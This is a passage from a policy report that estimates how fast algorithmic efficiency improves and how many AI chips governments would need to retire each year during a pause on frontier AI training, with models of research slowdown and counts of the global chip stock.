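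As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including an allowance for post-training. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the benchmarks with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold saving, or 47x a year (own calculation). Part of the improvement came from reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The newer model produced about seven times as much text on the benchmarks, and Scher estimates that it cost about $38 to run on them, against $3.40 for the older one. But the two models were close in capability even before post-training, so most of the saving in training compute looks genuine.

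The 60x figure is fragile. The line for one capability level implies that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold in a year. That series starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used far more compute than a similarly capable Anthropic model released about a week later. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57x to about 25x (own calculation). Compute estimates are also noisy, and always picking the model that used the least compute tends to select models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200x because of a couple of such errors.

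A commenter argued that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and the same 16x for the median. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

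Scher and the commenter also made forecasts. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model that had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³, or about 13-fold. Even the commenter, who was sceptical of the method, therefore expected progress well above 3x on this measure. The forecasts are now harder to check because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index and, according to Globaia, re-scored only the newest models in version 5.

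### The same year of progress, measured both ways

Suppose the strongest model on the first day of a pause took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that frontier progress is 6x a year and catch-up progress is 20x. At the H100's rated peak speed, a 90-day run of that size needs about 6,500 H100e. Real runs need more because chips rarely reach their peak, but this doesn't change the comparison between the two rates.

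A year later, the company that trained the original model could use the same 6,500 H100e and the newest methods to train one that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. This model would be more capable than any earlier one. A smaller company that only wanted to match the original model would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 325 H100e for 90 days (own calculations).

Better methods alone would have reduced the smaller company's requirement to about 1,080 H100e. In this example, the remaining factor of 3.3 arises because a strong model already exists. Competitors know that the goal is attainable and may learn how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent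 excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, as catch-up estimates generally do.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. It doesn't raise the frontier in the same way, because it doesn't let a developer go beyond the best teacher model for the same compute. This distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a frontier model, from GPT-4.5.

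A pause could remove much of this help. Normally the teachers keep improving, so a developer trying to match last year's best model can learn from this year's. If nobody may train a stronger model, the best teacher stays the same, and competitors can learn only so much from it. Owners could also restrict access to their best models. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Some distillation would continue, because developers could still use models whose weights (the trained parameters) are already public.

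If catch-up progress stayed at 20x a year for two years, 16 H100e could match the original model in 90 days, and MIRI's agreement would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. If the extra factor of 3.3 came only once, it would take 54 H100e (own calculations).

Nobody knows how much of catch-up progress comes from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, and including them lowered the estimate slightly, from 6x to 5x. They also warn that companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. The factor of 3.3 is therefore only an illustration.

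### What the estimates leave out

Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates. Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it, and according to Epoch AI none of the estimates fully captures its gains. Early reasoning models were equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal, unexplained figure of 3x a year for post-training. Multiplying it by 3x for pre-training gives 9x a year (own calculation). This is close to Epoch AI's best guess from February 2026 of 10x a year for all training compute. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain this guess is, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

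Better data count towards g in most of these studies because they reduce the compute a developer needs, but the studies can't show how much of the gain comes from data. Epoch AI thinks data may explain most of the recent progress, including data that existing AI models generate to train new ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues probably missed some of this progress because they tested how well models predict Wikipedia text, which is a poor test of data chosen to teach programming or mathematics.

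Tools built around a model, such as software that lets it search the web or run its own code, can also make it more useful without new training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that most estimates neglect such tools. Ho, Denain and colleagues deliberately excluded the many specialised set-ups built for a well-known programming benchmark. This makes their comparison of models cleaner, but g therefore understates what a fixed stock of chips could do with better tools.

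The falling price of inference (running a finished model) is a separate measure. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3x a year to algorithmic progress. This rate matters to a government worried that AI systems will do AI research during a pause, because it determines how many of them the remaining chips can run. At 3x, keeping that number constant would again mean retiring 67 percent of the chip stock a year.

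| Source | Data | Yearly progress | Range | Main gap or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8–5.3x, later 1.5–64x | Pre-training only |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizons | 3.5x | 2–37x | Effect of compute from two model families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x | Effect of compute from three model families |
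| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Same | 9x | 3–40x | May not hold for the largest models |
| Scher, catch-up | Models from 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x around a view of 20x | Sensitive to single models |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10x | 2–50x | Judgement, not a measurement |
| *The Price of Progress*, inference | Prices of running benchmarks | 3x | – | Doesn't measure training |

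Newer work has done little to narrow the range. In October 2026, Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could speed itself up without more chips, using estimates of efficiency that differ by a factor of ten. This input accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the others combined.

More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. According to Globaia's summary, a METR assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assume, and training compute grows fourfold a year, a 1.4-fold speed-up would raise g from 6 to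 about 21, and a twofold speed-up would raise it to 144 (own calculations).

The 144 isn't credible as a lasting rate for the whole industry. The calculation uses one company's results and assumes that the entire speed-up came from training efficiency, though some may have come from more efficient inference or better tools. METR also thinks that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI systems helping researchers, and these systems need chips too. But the calculation shows that g could easily have risen above 6 since the published studies collected their data.

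### Choosing a rate for the purpose

The jump at restart depends on what the largest possible training run could achieve with new methods, so the retirement rule needs frontier progress.

Catch-up progress is the right measure for a different decision, which is how small a cluster inspectors must be able to find. At 20x a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to one H100e in 11 months, compared with two and a half years at 3x (own calculation). A government that based its inspection rules on the 3x figure could have a limit that is far too high within the first year.

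Using the catch-up rate in the retirement rule wouldn't solve this. At 20x, governments would leave 750,000 H100e in service after one year, compared with 2.5 million at 6x. In the example above, 325 H100e were enough to match the original model by then, so 750,000 would still be enough for more than 2,000 such clusters (own calculations). Retiring chips does far more to limit the largest runs than small ones, so inspectors would have to find and watch the small clusters whichever rate governments chose.

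The worked examples start from 3x, which is a reasonable low value for the retirement rule. It is probably too low, because it leaves out most gains since 2023 and several estimates that include them are higher. It is still a useful test, since a programme that can't retire the 67 percent of the stock each year that 3x requires would also fail at every higher value.

The best central value is 6x, because it comes from the study with the most varied capability data, describes the most capable models, and includes some gains from post-training. The main alternative is Epoch AI's guess of 10x. The recent acceleration supports it, but it draws partly on catch-up estimates, which overstate what a company could gain at the frontier. Researchers measured all these rates while compute was growing fast, and a pause with a shrinking stock of chips would probably slow them.

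A high value of 20x covers the possibility that the acceleration is real and continues. The simple regression by Ho, Denain and colleagues and their Llama 3.1 family both give that figure. Applying the time-horizon formula to the recent four-month doubling time gives 24x, and a 1.4-fold speed-up from 6x gives 21x. These results share some data and assumptions, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they make 20x hard to dismiss. Scher's 60x is too high for this purpose because it measures catch-up and depends heavily on one capability level.

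| Planning value | g | Yearly retirement rate | Half-life of the stock | H100e left after one year, from 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 67% | 7.6 months | 5 million |
| Central | 6 | 83% | 4.6 months | 2.5 million |
| High | 20 | 95% | 2.8 months | 750,000 |

All the rates in the table are this report's own calculations. Governments would need to revise them as evidence came in, which would be harder during a pause because nobody would be training new frontier models to measure. Researchers could still track how much capability developers get from training runs just below the legal cap. They would need to make some allowance for distillation, which would make these small runs overstate how good the training methods are. If the adjusted results improved faster than 6x a year, the retirement rate would probably have to rise.

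## How a shrinking chip stock slows algorithmic progress

The retirement rule treats g as fixed, but researchers measured it while developers' compute was growing each year. Developers need chips to test new ideas, and some ideas help only in very large training runs. Retiring chips should therefore slow algorithmic progress, so governments would need to retire fewer of them.

### Why research needs chips

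Researchers typically test a new training method by training one model with it and one without, then comparing the results. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, or the reverse, so they also want to test at several sizes. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, identifies compute for large experiments as a likely bottleneck. It is uncertain how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, because some new algorithms work only at large scale.

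Epoch AI gives an example of each kind of method. Multi-query attention saves memory in language models. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit, but it became very important once models grew. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it in large ones.

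Researchers may still discover methods that work well at large scale by running small experiments. Critics of the view that progress depends on compute point out that researchers first found multi-query attention and the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about an hour on one H100. A much smaller stock of chips would therefore slow discovery but not end it.

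*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* describes the relationship with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the accumulated gain in algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra compute speeds up research, and β determines how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to it. Halving the growth of all research and training compute would then halve the growth of METR's time horizon.

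The steady-state result doesn't apply to a shrinking stock. It would imply that algorithms get worse each year, but researchers don't forget what they have learned. The original equation still works, because it gives slower progress when E falls but never negative progress. Using it requires a value for λ and a decision about β.

### How much past progress came from scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the standard estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, removing or changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all those tested, including the switch from the LSTM (an older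 design that reads text one word at a time) to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

A gain of less than tenfold is far short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the error fell as compute rose. With ten times more compute, the part of the error that training can remove fell by about 19 percent in Transformers and 14 percent in LSTMs (own calculation from their fitted exponents), so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute developers were using in 2017, the factor is about 77. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro"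 Transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017. Its error fell at almost the same rate as a modern Transformer's, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. For a run with 100 times more compute, their rule gives about 29 times more parameters and 3.5 times more text (own calculation). In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both by the same factor, about tenfold in this example. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

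Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | No |

On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations whose benefits grow with compute account for 88 percent of the total. The study therefore suggests that compute, rather than time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Over such a period, a single method that becomes more valuable with compute would look like a steady stream of new discoveries, even if nobody discovered anything after it.

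The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models would keep improving by about 63 percent a year until 2028 when compared with LSTMs, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the models would use the same methods throughout. A retirement programme should use the Transformer baseline, since what matters is how much methods improve after a pause begins.

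Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a doubling time for efficiency of about 7 months when compute grows and about 13 months when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower rate corresponds to g = 1.9, so r = 1 − 1/g gives a retirement rate of 47 percent (own calculation). Even this slower progress came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer.

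I would not base a retirement programme on 1.9, because of the study's limits. Its largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP (own estimate), so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend about 100,000-fold. Making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer trends a quarter smaller or larger gives a total gain between 485-fold and almost 36,000-fold. The two large innovations account for most of the gain across that range, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The team didn't test better data, and it left out reasoning and other post-training methods, which have probably produced much of the progress since 2023.

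Compute grew throughout the period, so studies of past models also can't show what researchers would have discovered if it had stood still. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a model from 2017. Retiring 99 percent of the world's AI capacity would leave plenty of chips for research on that scale.

Because an algorithm's benefit can depend on scale, retiring chips may only delay some progress until a government lets the stock grow again. Forethought notes that an algorithm that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain with far more compute. Researchers could find such an algorithm during a pause, see a small benefit, and get the rest when factories reopen.

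### What happens when compute stops growing

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much research slows without new chips, using the forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, research effort depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Adding coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of chips to test the new code. Only some of the model's inputs are based on data, and the rest are the modellers' intuitive guesses.

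One input is an estimate, drawn from interviews and surveys of researchers, that ten times more experiment compute would give about 2.5 times more research effort. This implies that research effort rises with experiment compute to the power 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

The group used the model to test a freeze, in which compute for experiments and training stops growing but nobody removes chips. The test used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers. The milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of a company's coding. In the run without a freeze, superintelligence followed 1.33 years after that milestone.

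| Compute growth | Automated Coder arrives | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Freezing compute in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by nine years, but a freeze in 2029 delays it by only about one. Researchers keep their existing chips in a freeze and lose only the additional ones that would have arrived later, so the loss builds up over time. Compute for experiments now grows about threefold a year, so researchers would have about a third of what they would otherwise have had after one year, and about a twenty-seventh after three (own calculations). If the milestone is only a year away when the freeze starts, researchers reach it before much of the loss has built up.

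The modellers also gave a simpler version of the calculation. About 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from more compute, and the rest from more people, so a freeze cuts that growth to about 30 percent of its normal rate. The rate of algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30 percent of normal too, and averages about half its normal value over the first twelve years. A freeze also stops the growth in training compute, which normally accounts for roughly half of overall progress, so overall progress becomes about four times slower.

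These forecasts may already be out of date. The AI Futures Project has since reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With the new date, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about eighteen months before the milestone, and the delay would probably be much closer to the one-year case than to the nine-year one.

Unlike a freeze, retirement removes chips that researchers are using, so it slows research from the first month. In a modified version of the model, a company's compute for research and training falls to a tenth and stays there. AI progress becomes about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is more than the factor of 2.5 because a company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to build an equally capable model, and finding them uses up more of the easy ideas. Training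 also takes longer.

Governments that want to slow research would do better to retire chips early, because the loss of chips has less time to have an effect once AI systems are close to automating research.

### The corrected retirement curve

The 0.4 figure is enough to correct the retirement rule. The derivation and numbers in the rest of this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

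If research slows with compute to the power 0.4, the speed of algorithmic progress at any moment is

ln g × (C/C₀)^0.4

where C₀ is the stock on the first day of the pause. With a tenth of the chips, algorithms improve at 40 percent of their original speed. To keep effective compute flat, the stock has to shrink exactly as fast as algorithms improve, so

dC/dt = −ln g × (C/C₀)^0.4 × C

The solution is

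C/C₀ = (1 + 0.4 × ln g × t)^(−1/0.4)

with t in years. At g = 3, the stock after one year is 1.44^(−2.5), or 40 percent of the original, so governments have to retire 60 percent in the first year instead of 67 percent. By then research is running at about 69 percent of its original speed. This is equivalent to a g of about 2.1, so the second year requires less.

| Years since the pause began | Left at g = 3 without the correction | Left at g = 3 with it | Retired in that year | Left at g = 6 with it | Retired in that year |
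|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 6.0 million | 60% | 3.9 million | 74% |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 3.1 million | 49% | 1.6 million | 58% |
| 3 | 560,000 | 1.8 million | 41% | 850,000 | 48% |
| 5 | 62,000 | 820,000 | 31% | 330,000 | 35% |
| 10 | 250 | 220,000 | 19% | 79,000 | 21% |

The stocks start at 15 million H100e. At g = 3, about 5 percent of the stock remains after five years, compared with 0.4 percent under the basic rule, because algorithms have improved 18-fold instead of 243-fold. By then, the required pace of retirement has fallen to about 29 percent a year.

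The choice of g matters a great deal in the first few years and much less later. In the tenth year, governments would have to retire 19 percent of the stock at g = 3 and 21 percent at g = 6. At g = 20, the high planning value, they would have to retire 86 percent in the first year but only 22 percent in the tenth. The rates converge because faster progress requires the stock to shrink sooner, which slows research sooner.

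The correction also makes the projected outcome much better for programmes that retire too few chips each year. Under the basic rule, effective compute grows forever in these programmes. With the correction, research keeps slowing as the chip stock shrinks, so any constant retirement rate eventually outpaces algorithmic progress, and effective compute peaks and then falls.

| Constant yearly retirement | Peak effective compute at g = 3 | Reached after | Peak at g = 6 | Reached after |
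|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 340× | 18 years | Over 200,000× | 23 years |
| 30% | 11× | 8 years | 410× | 11 years |
| 40% | 2.6× | 3.7 years | 23× | 6 years |
| 50% | 1.4× | 1.7 years | 4.9× | 3.4 years |
| 60% | 1.05× | 6 months | 2.0× | 1.8 years |

At g = 3, if half the stock is retired every year, effective compute rises by about 36 percent before falling back to its starting level, a little over three and a half years after the retirements begin. Under the basic rule, it would grow by half every year with the same programme. Retiring 20 percent a year is still far too little. The peak values for slow programmes are rough, because they depend on the correction holding for decades.

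The curve depends on these assumptions:

- Compute for research falls in proportion to the total stock.
- Research slows as soon as the chips are gone. In practice, results from earlier experiments would keep algorithms improving for some months, so the first year would need somewhat more retirement than 60 percent.
- The power of 0.4 holds for cuts as well as additions, and for an 18-fold cut in five years. The researchers answered a question about ten times more compute, and nobody has tested the reverse.
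- Human and AI researchers supply the same amount of labour, with the same skill, throughout the pause.
- Each improvement is as easy to find as the one before.
- A new method gives the same gain in a small training run as in a large one.

The third assumption probably understates the slowdown, because each lost chip should matter more as chips become scarce relative to researchers. In the AI Futures Model, compute and coding labour are slight complements, so neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If compute were the only bottleneck, the exponent in the model would be 0.65. With g = 3, governments would retire 56 percent of chips in the first year at that exponent and 63 percent at an exponent of 0.2, so the first-year result hardly changes. After five years, they would have 1.4 million H100e left at 0.65 and about 370,000 at 0.2.

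### Companies could cut service first

Companies wouldn't have to cut research in proportion to their chips, because they could serve fewer customers and keep the experiments going. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for its users. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D.

Suppose every company splits its chips evenly between research and service, and retires all its service chips before any research chips. Research then runs at full speed until half the stock is gone, which takes 7.6 months at g = 3. After that, every chip retired is a research chip. Governments would have to retire 66 percent of the stock in the first year, almost as much as under the basic rule. After five years, about 515,000 H100e would be left, compared with 820,000 under the basic rule.

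The true buffer may be larger, because most of the world's AI chips don't do frontier research. The five companies in Epoch AI's data used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, roughly 41 percent of the world stock. If each company used half of its chips for R&D, frontier research would take up a fifth of the stock. Companies could then maintain their research computing power for almost 18 months by renting chips that other owners had used for something else. The stock would be about 290,000 H100e after five years.

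A pause would also free some compute for research, since companies couldn't use it for large training runs. The gain would be limited, because Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 already went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

Companies would have commercial reasons to keep serving some customers as the chip stock shrinks. Paying customers help fund research, and a company that cut them off could lose them to a competitor. Users might also complain to the governments that were retiring the chips. I expect companies to protect research only partly, but a planner should assume that computing for research falls more slowly than the chip stock, particularly in the first year. Legal limits on research could instead force companies to cut research first.

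### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of the research, so the fourth assumption, that the supply of research labour stays constant, depends on how many of these systems the remaining chips can run.

If models' running costs fall as fast as their training costs, a programme that holds effective compute flat would also hold the number of AI researchers flat, because each remaining chip could run more of them. If running costs fall more slowly, the number drops. At g = 6 and without any slowdown in research, for example, governments would leave a sixth of the chips in use after one year. If running costs fall threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, those chips could run only half as many AI researchers as before.

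Companies could instead move chips from serving customers to running more AI researchers, but the gain would probably be small. The AI Futures Project estimates that 100 times more coding labour would roughly double research effort, so doubling the number of AI coders would raise it by about 11 percent. No amount of extra coding labour alone could raise it more than 15-fold, because the experiments would still need chips.

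*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* derives such a ceiling from a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, in this case labour and compute. It holds compute fixed, gives the inputs equal weight, and treats them as mild complements. Under these assumptions, research output levels off at 32 times its starting level as labour grows without limit. In this formula the ceiling is proportional to compute, so with a tenth of the chips it would be 3.2 times the original starting level.

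METR (2026) studied how much AI coding tools help researchers at Anthropic. It treated research as a combination of code and other work, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. In the simplest calculation, if code accounted for 30 percent of the value of research, producing ten times as much code would only double research output. The gain would be smaller if the two kinds of work depended on each other.

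The gains from AI systems have been modest compared with how much of the work they do. By one informal estimate, they were writing over 70 percent of Anthropic's code in October 2025, though much of it was of low value. METR later found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, and attributed this mostly to AI help. Such a doubling would still be a serious problem for a retirement programme. If research speed doubled from g = 3 at the start of a pause, governments would have one year to do what the corrected curve gives them two years to do, and would have to retire 79 percent of the stock in the first year. The planning value of 6x already includes part of this effect, so adding a doubling to it would partly count the same progress twice.

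Better research taste is the larger danger, because an AI system that chose better experiments would need fewer chips to make the same progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows for a feedback loop in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last. With one modeller's settings, this happens in 38 percent of cases. But in the model, taste improves as effective compute grows. Holding effective compute flat and capping training would stop AI systems from developing better taste. If retirement fell behind, effective compute would grow and taste could improve with it, which would speed up research and increase the retirement needed. There is no good evidence about whether this speed-up would outweigh the slowdown from fewer chips.

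### If ideas get harder to find

The corrected curve assumes that the next improvement is as easy to find as the last. The equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* allows for the opposite through the exponent β. Compute for experiments has been growing about threefold a year. If algorithms have also improved threefold a year, and compute is the only input to research, λ and β must be equal. With λ at 0.4, β is then 0.4 as well, and the corrected curve becomes

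C/C₀ = (1 + 0.8 × ln g × t)^(−1/0.8)

At g = 3, governments would have to retire 55 percent of the stock in the first year, and 1.8 million H100e would remain after five years. By then, the required retirement rate would have fallen to about 18 percent a year.

Under the same assumption, freezing the chip stock would slow algorithmic progress even if nobody retired any chips. Algorithms would improve about 18-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

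How fast ideas run out is hard to measure, and β = 0.4 is only the value that makes the equation reproduce a steady threefold rate. Research teams also grew over the same period. If part of past progress came from having more people, improvements must have become harder to find than β = 0.4 implies, and progress would slow further once teams stopped growing. It would slow even more if researchers left the field during a long pause.

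| Assumption, with g = 3 unless stated | Retired in the first year | H100e left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, no slowdown in research | 67% | 62,000 |
| AI systems double the speed of research | 79% | 220,000 |
| Research uses a fifth of the stock and companies protect it | 67% | 290,000 |
| Research uses half the stock and companies protect it | 66% | 515,000 |
| Corrected curve | 60% | 820,000 |
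| Exponent of 0.65 | 56% | 1.4 million |
| Ideas get harder to find | 55% | 1.8 million |
| Half of progress depends on growing compute (g = 1.9) | 43% | 1.9 million |

Every row except the basic rule includes the slowdown from having fewer chips. Across those rows, the stock that could remain after five years varies about 30-fold, but the first-year retirement rate varies only from 43 to 79 percent. Research can't slow much until a large part of the stock has gone, so the slowdown does little to reduce the retirements needed at the start. A government planning the first year should still expect to retire about two-thirds of its chips at g = 3, and three-quarters or more at g = 6. It can set the rate for later years once it has seen how much research has slowed.

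## How many chips there are and how fast they leave service unaided

Even if a smaller stock slows research, about 60 percent of the chips would have to leave service in the first year at g = 3. Some would leave without any policy, through attrition, because hardware breaks and owners throw out old machines. Governments would have to retire only the rest. Attrition depends mostly on the age of the stock, since companies seldom scrap chips they bought a year ago.

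### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial reports, media coverage and analysts' figures. Its *Methodology* explains the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI splits the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing hardware among chip models, using comments from earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number sold.

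Nvidia's shipment figures allow a rough check of the model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, using Huang's figures would raise the world total by roughly 0.9 million H100e, or about 5 percent (own calculation).

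The other estimates are based on weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPU chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which oversees their production, and a model of what each chip costs to make. Amazon has disclosed some volumes for its Trainium chips, but Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for these. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom.

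According to Epoch AI, the chips in the January 2026 count of 15 million H100e would alone draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, around twice New York City's average consumption. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a data centre needs, so the whole stock would require about 20 gigawatts (own calculation).

By May 2026 the estimate for the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million H100e sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation at the end of the year if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A planner should use the 20 million figure, because a chip in a warehouse can be in service soon after a pause begins. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

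Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a similar figure of 20 million, but it counts chips, not H100e. The two totals happen to be close because many weaker chips offset the powerful new ones. Nvidia made about half of the 20 million chips but supplied over 66 percent of the computing capacity.

The stock tripled in 2025 and has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, which would take the stock from 20 million H100e to 52 million by December 2026. Alternatively, if 2026 sales are 2.5 times the roughly 13 million sold in 2025, adding them to the 20 million gives 53 million (own calculations).

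The worked examples therefore start from a stock well below today's. The required percentages stay the same, but with 52 million H100e instead of 15 million, governments would have to remove about three and a half times as many chips.

### Most of the capacity is less than two years old

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have left service, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and old chips make up so little of the total. We can check this with the sales table behind the January count. It adds up to about 18 million H100e, broken down by year below (own calculations from Epoch AI's data).

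| Year of sale | Capacity sold (H100e) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280,000 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 7% |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 29% |
| 2025, partly complete | 11.2 million | 62% |

The 2025 figure includes Nvidia's and Google's chips only until about the start of November. At that point, half of the capacity in the table was less than eight months old.

If every chip had stopped working after three years, the total would be too high by about 2 percent, and if after two years, by about 9 percent. The count is therefore reliable on this point even though nobody knows exactly how long chips last. Epoch AI calls the effect of losses negligible because the stock grows far faster than it wears out. That reason would no longer hold in a pause that stopped production, because losses would then be the only thing changing the stock.

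### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers in December 2025 include the compute they used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
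| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Their combined 6.1 million H100e was 31 percent of the 20 million sold by then, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably in operation (own calculations). Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements use much of the rest. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research and other uses.

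Owners decide when to scrap their chips, so attrition would depend heavily on when five companies replaced their equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents and Meta about 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips.

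### Breaking down, being replaced and losing value on paper

Estimates that AI chips last three or six years may refer to different things. A chip can fail physically, or its owner can replace it while it still works because a newer one does the same work more cheaply. Accountants also write down a chip's value each year regardless of its condition.

Depreciation removes no computing capacity. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 and depreciates it over six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. After six years the chip is worth nothing in the accounts, but it can still perform as many operations per second as when it was new.

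Large owners depreciate their servers over five to six years. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft used six years for most of their servers, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon shortened its period from six years to five for some of its equipment that year, citing the faster pace of AI development. These schedules are weak evidence of how long companies expect to keep their chips, partly because a longer schedule lowers the yearly cost and so raises reported profits.

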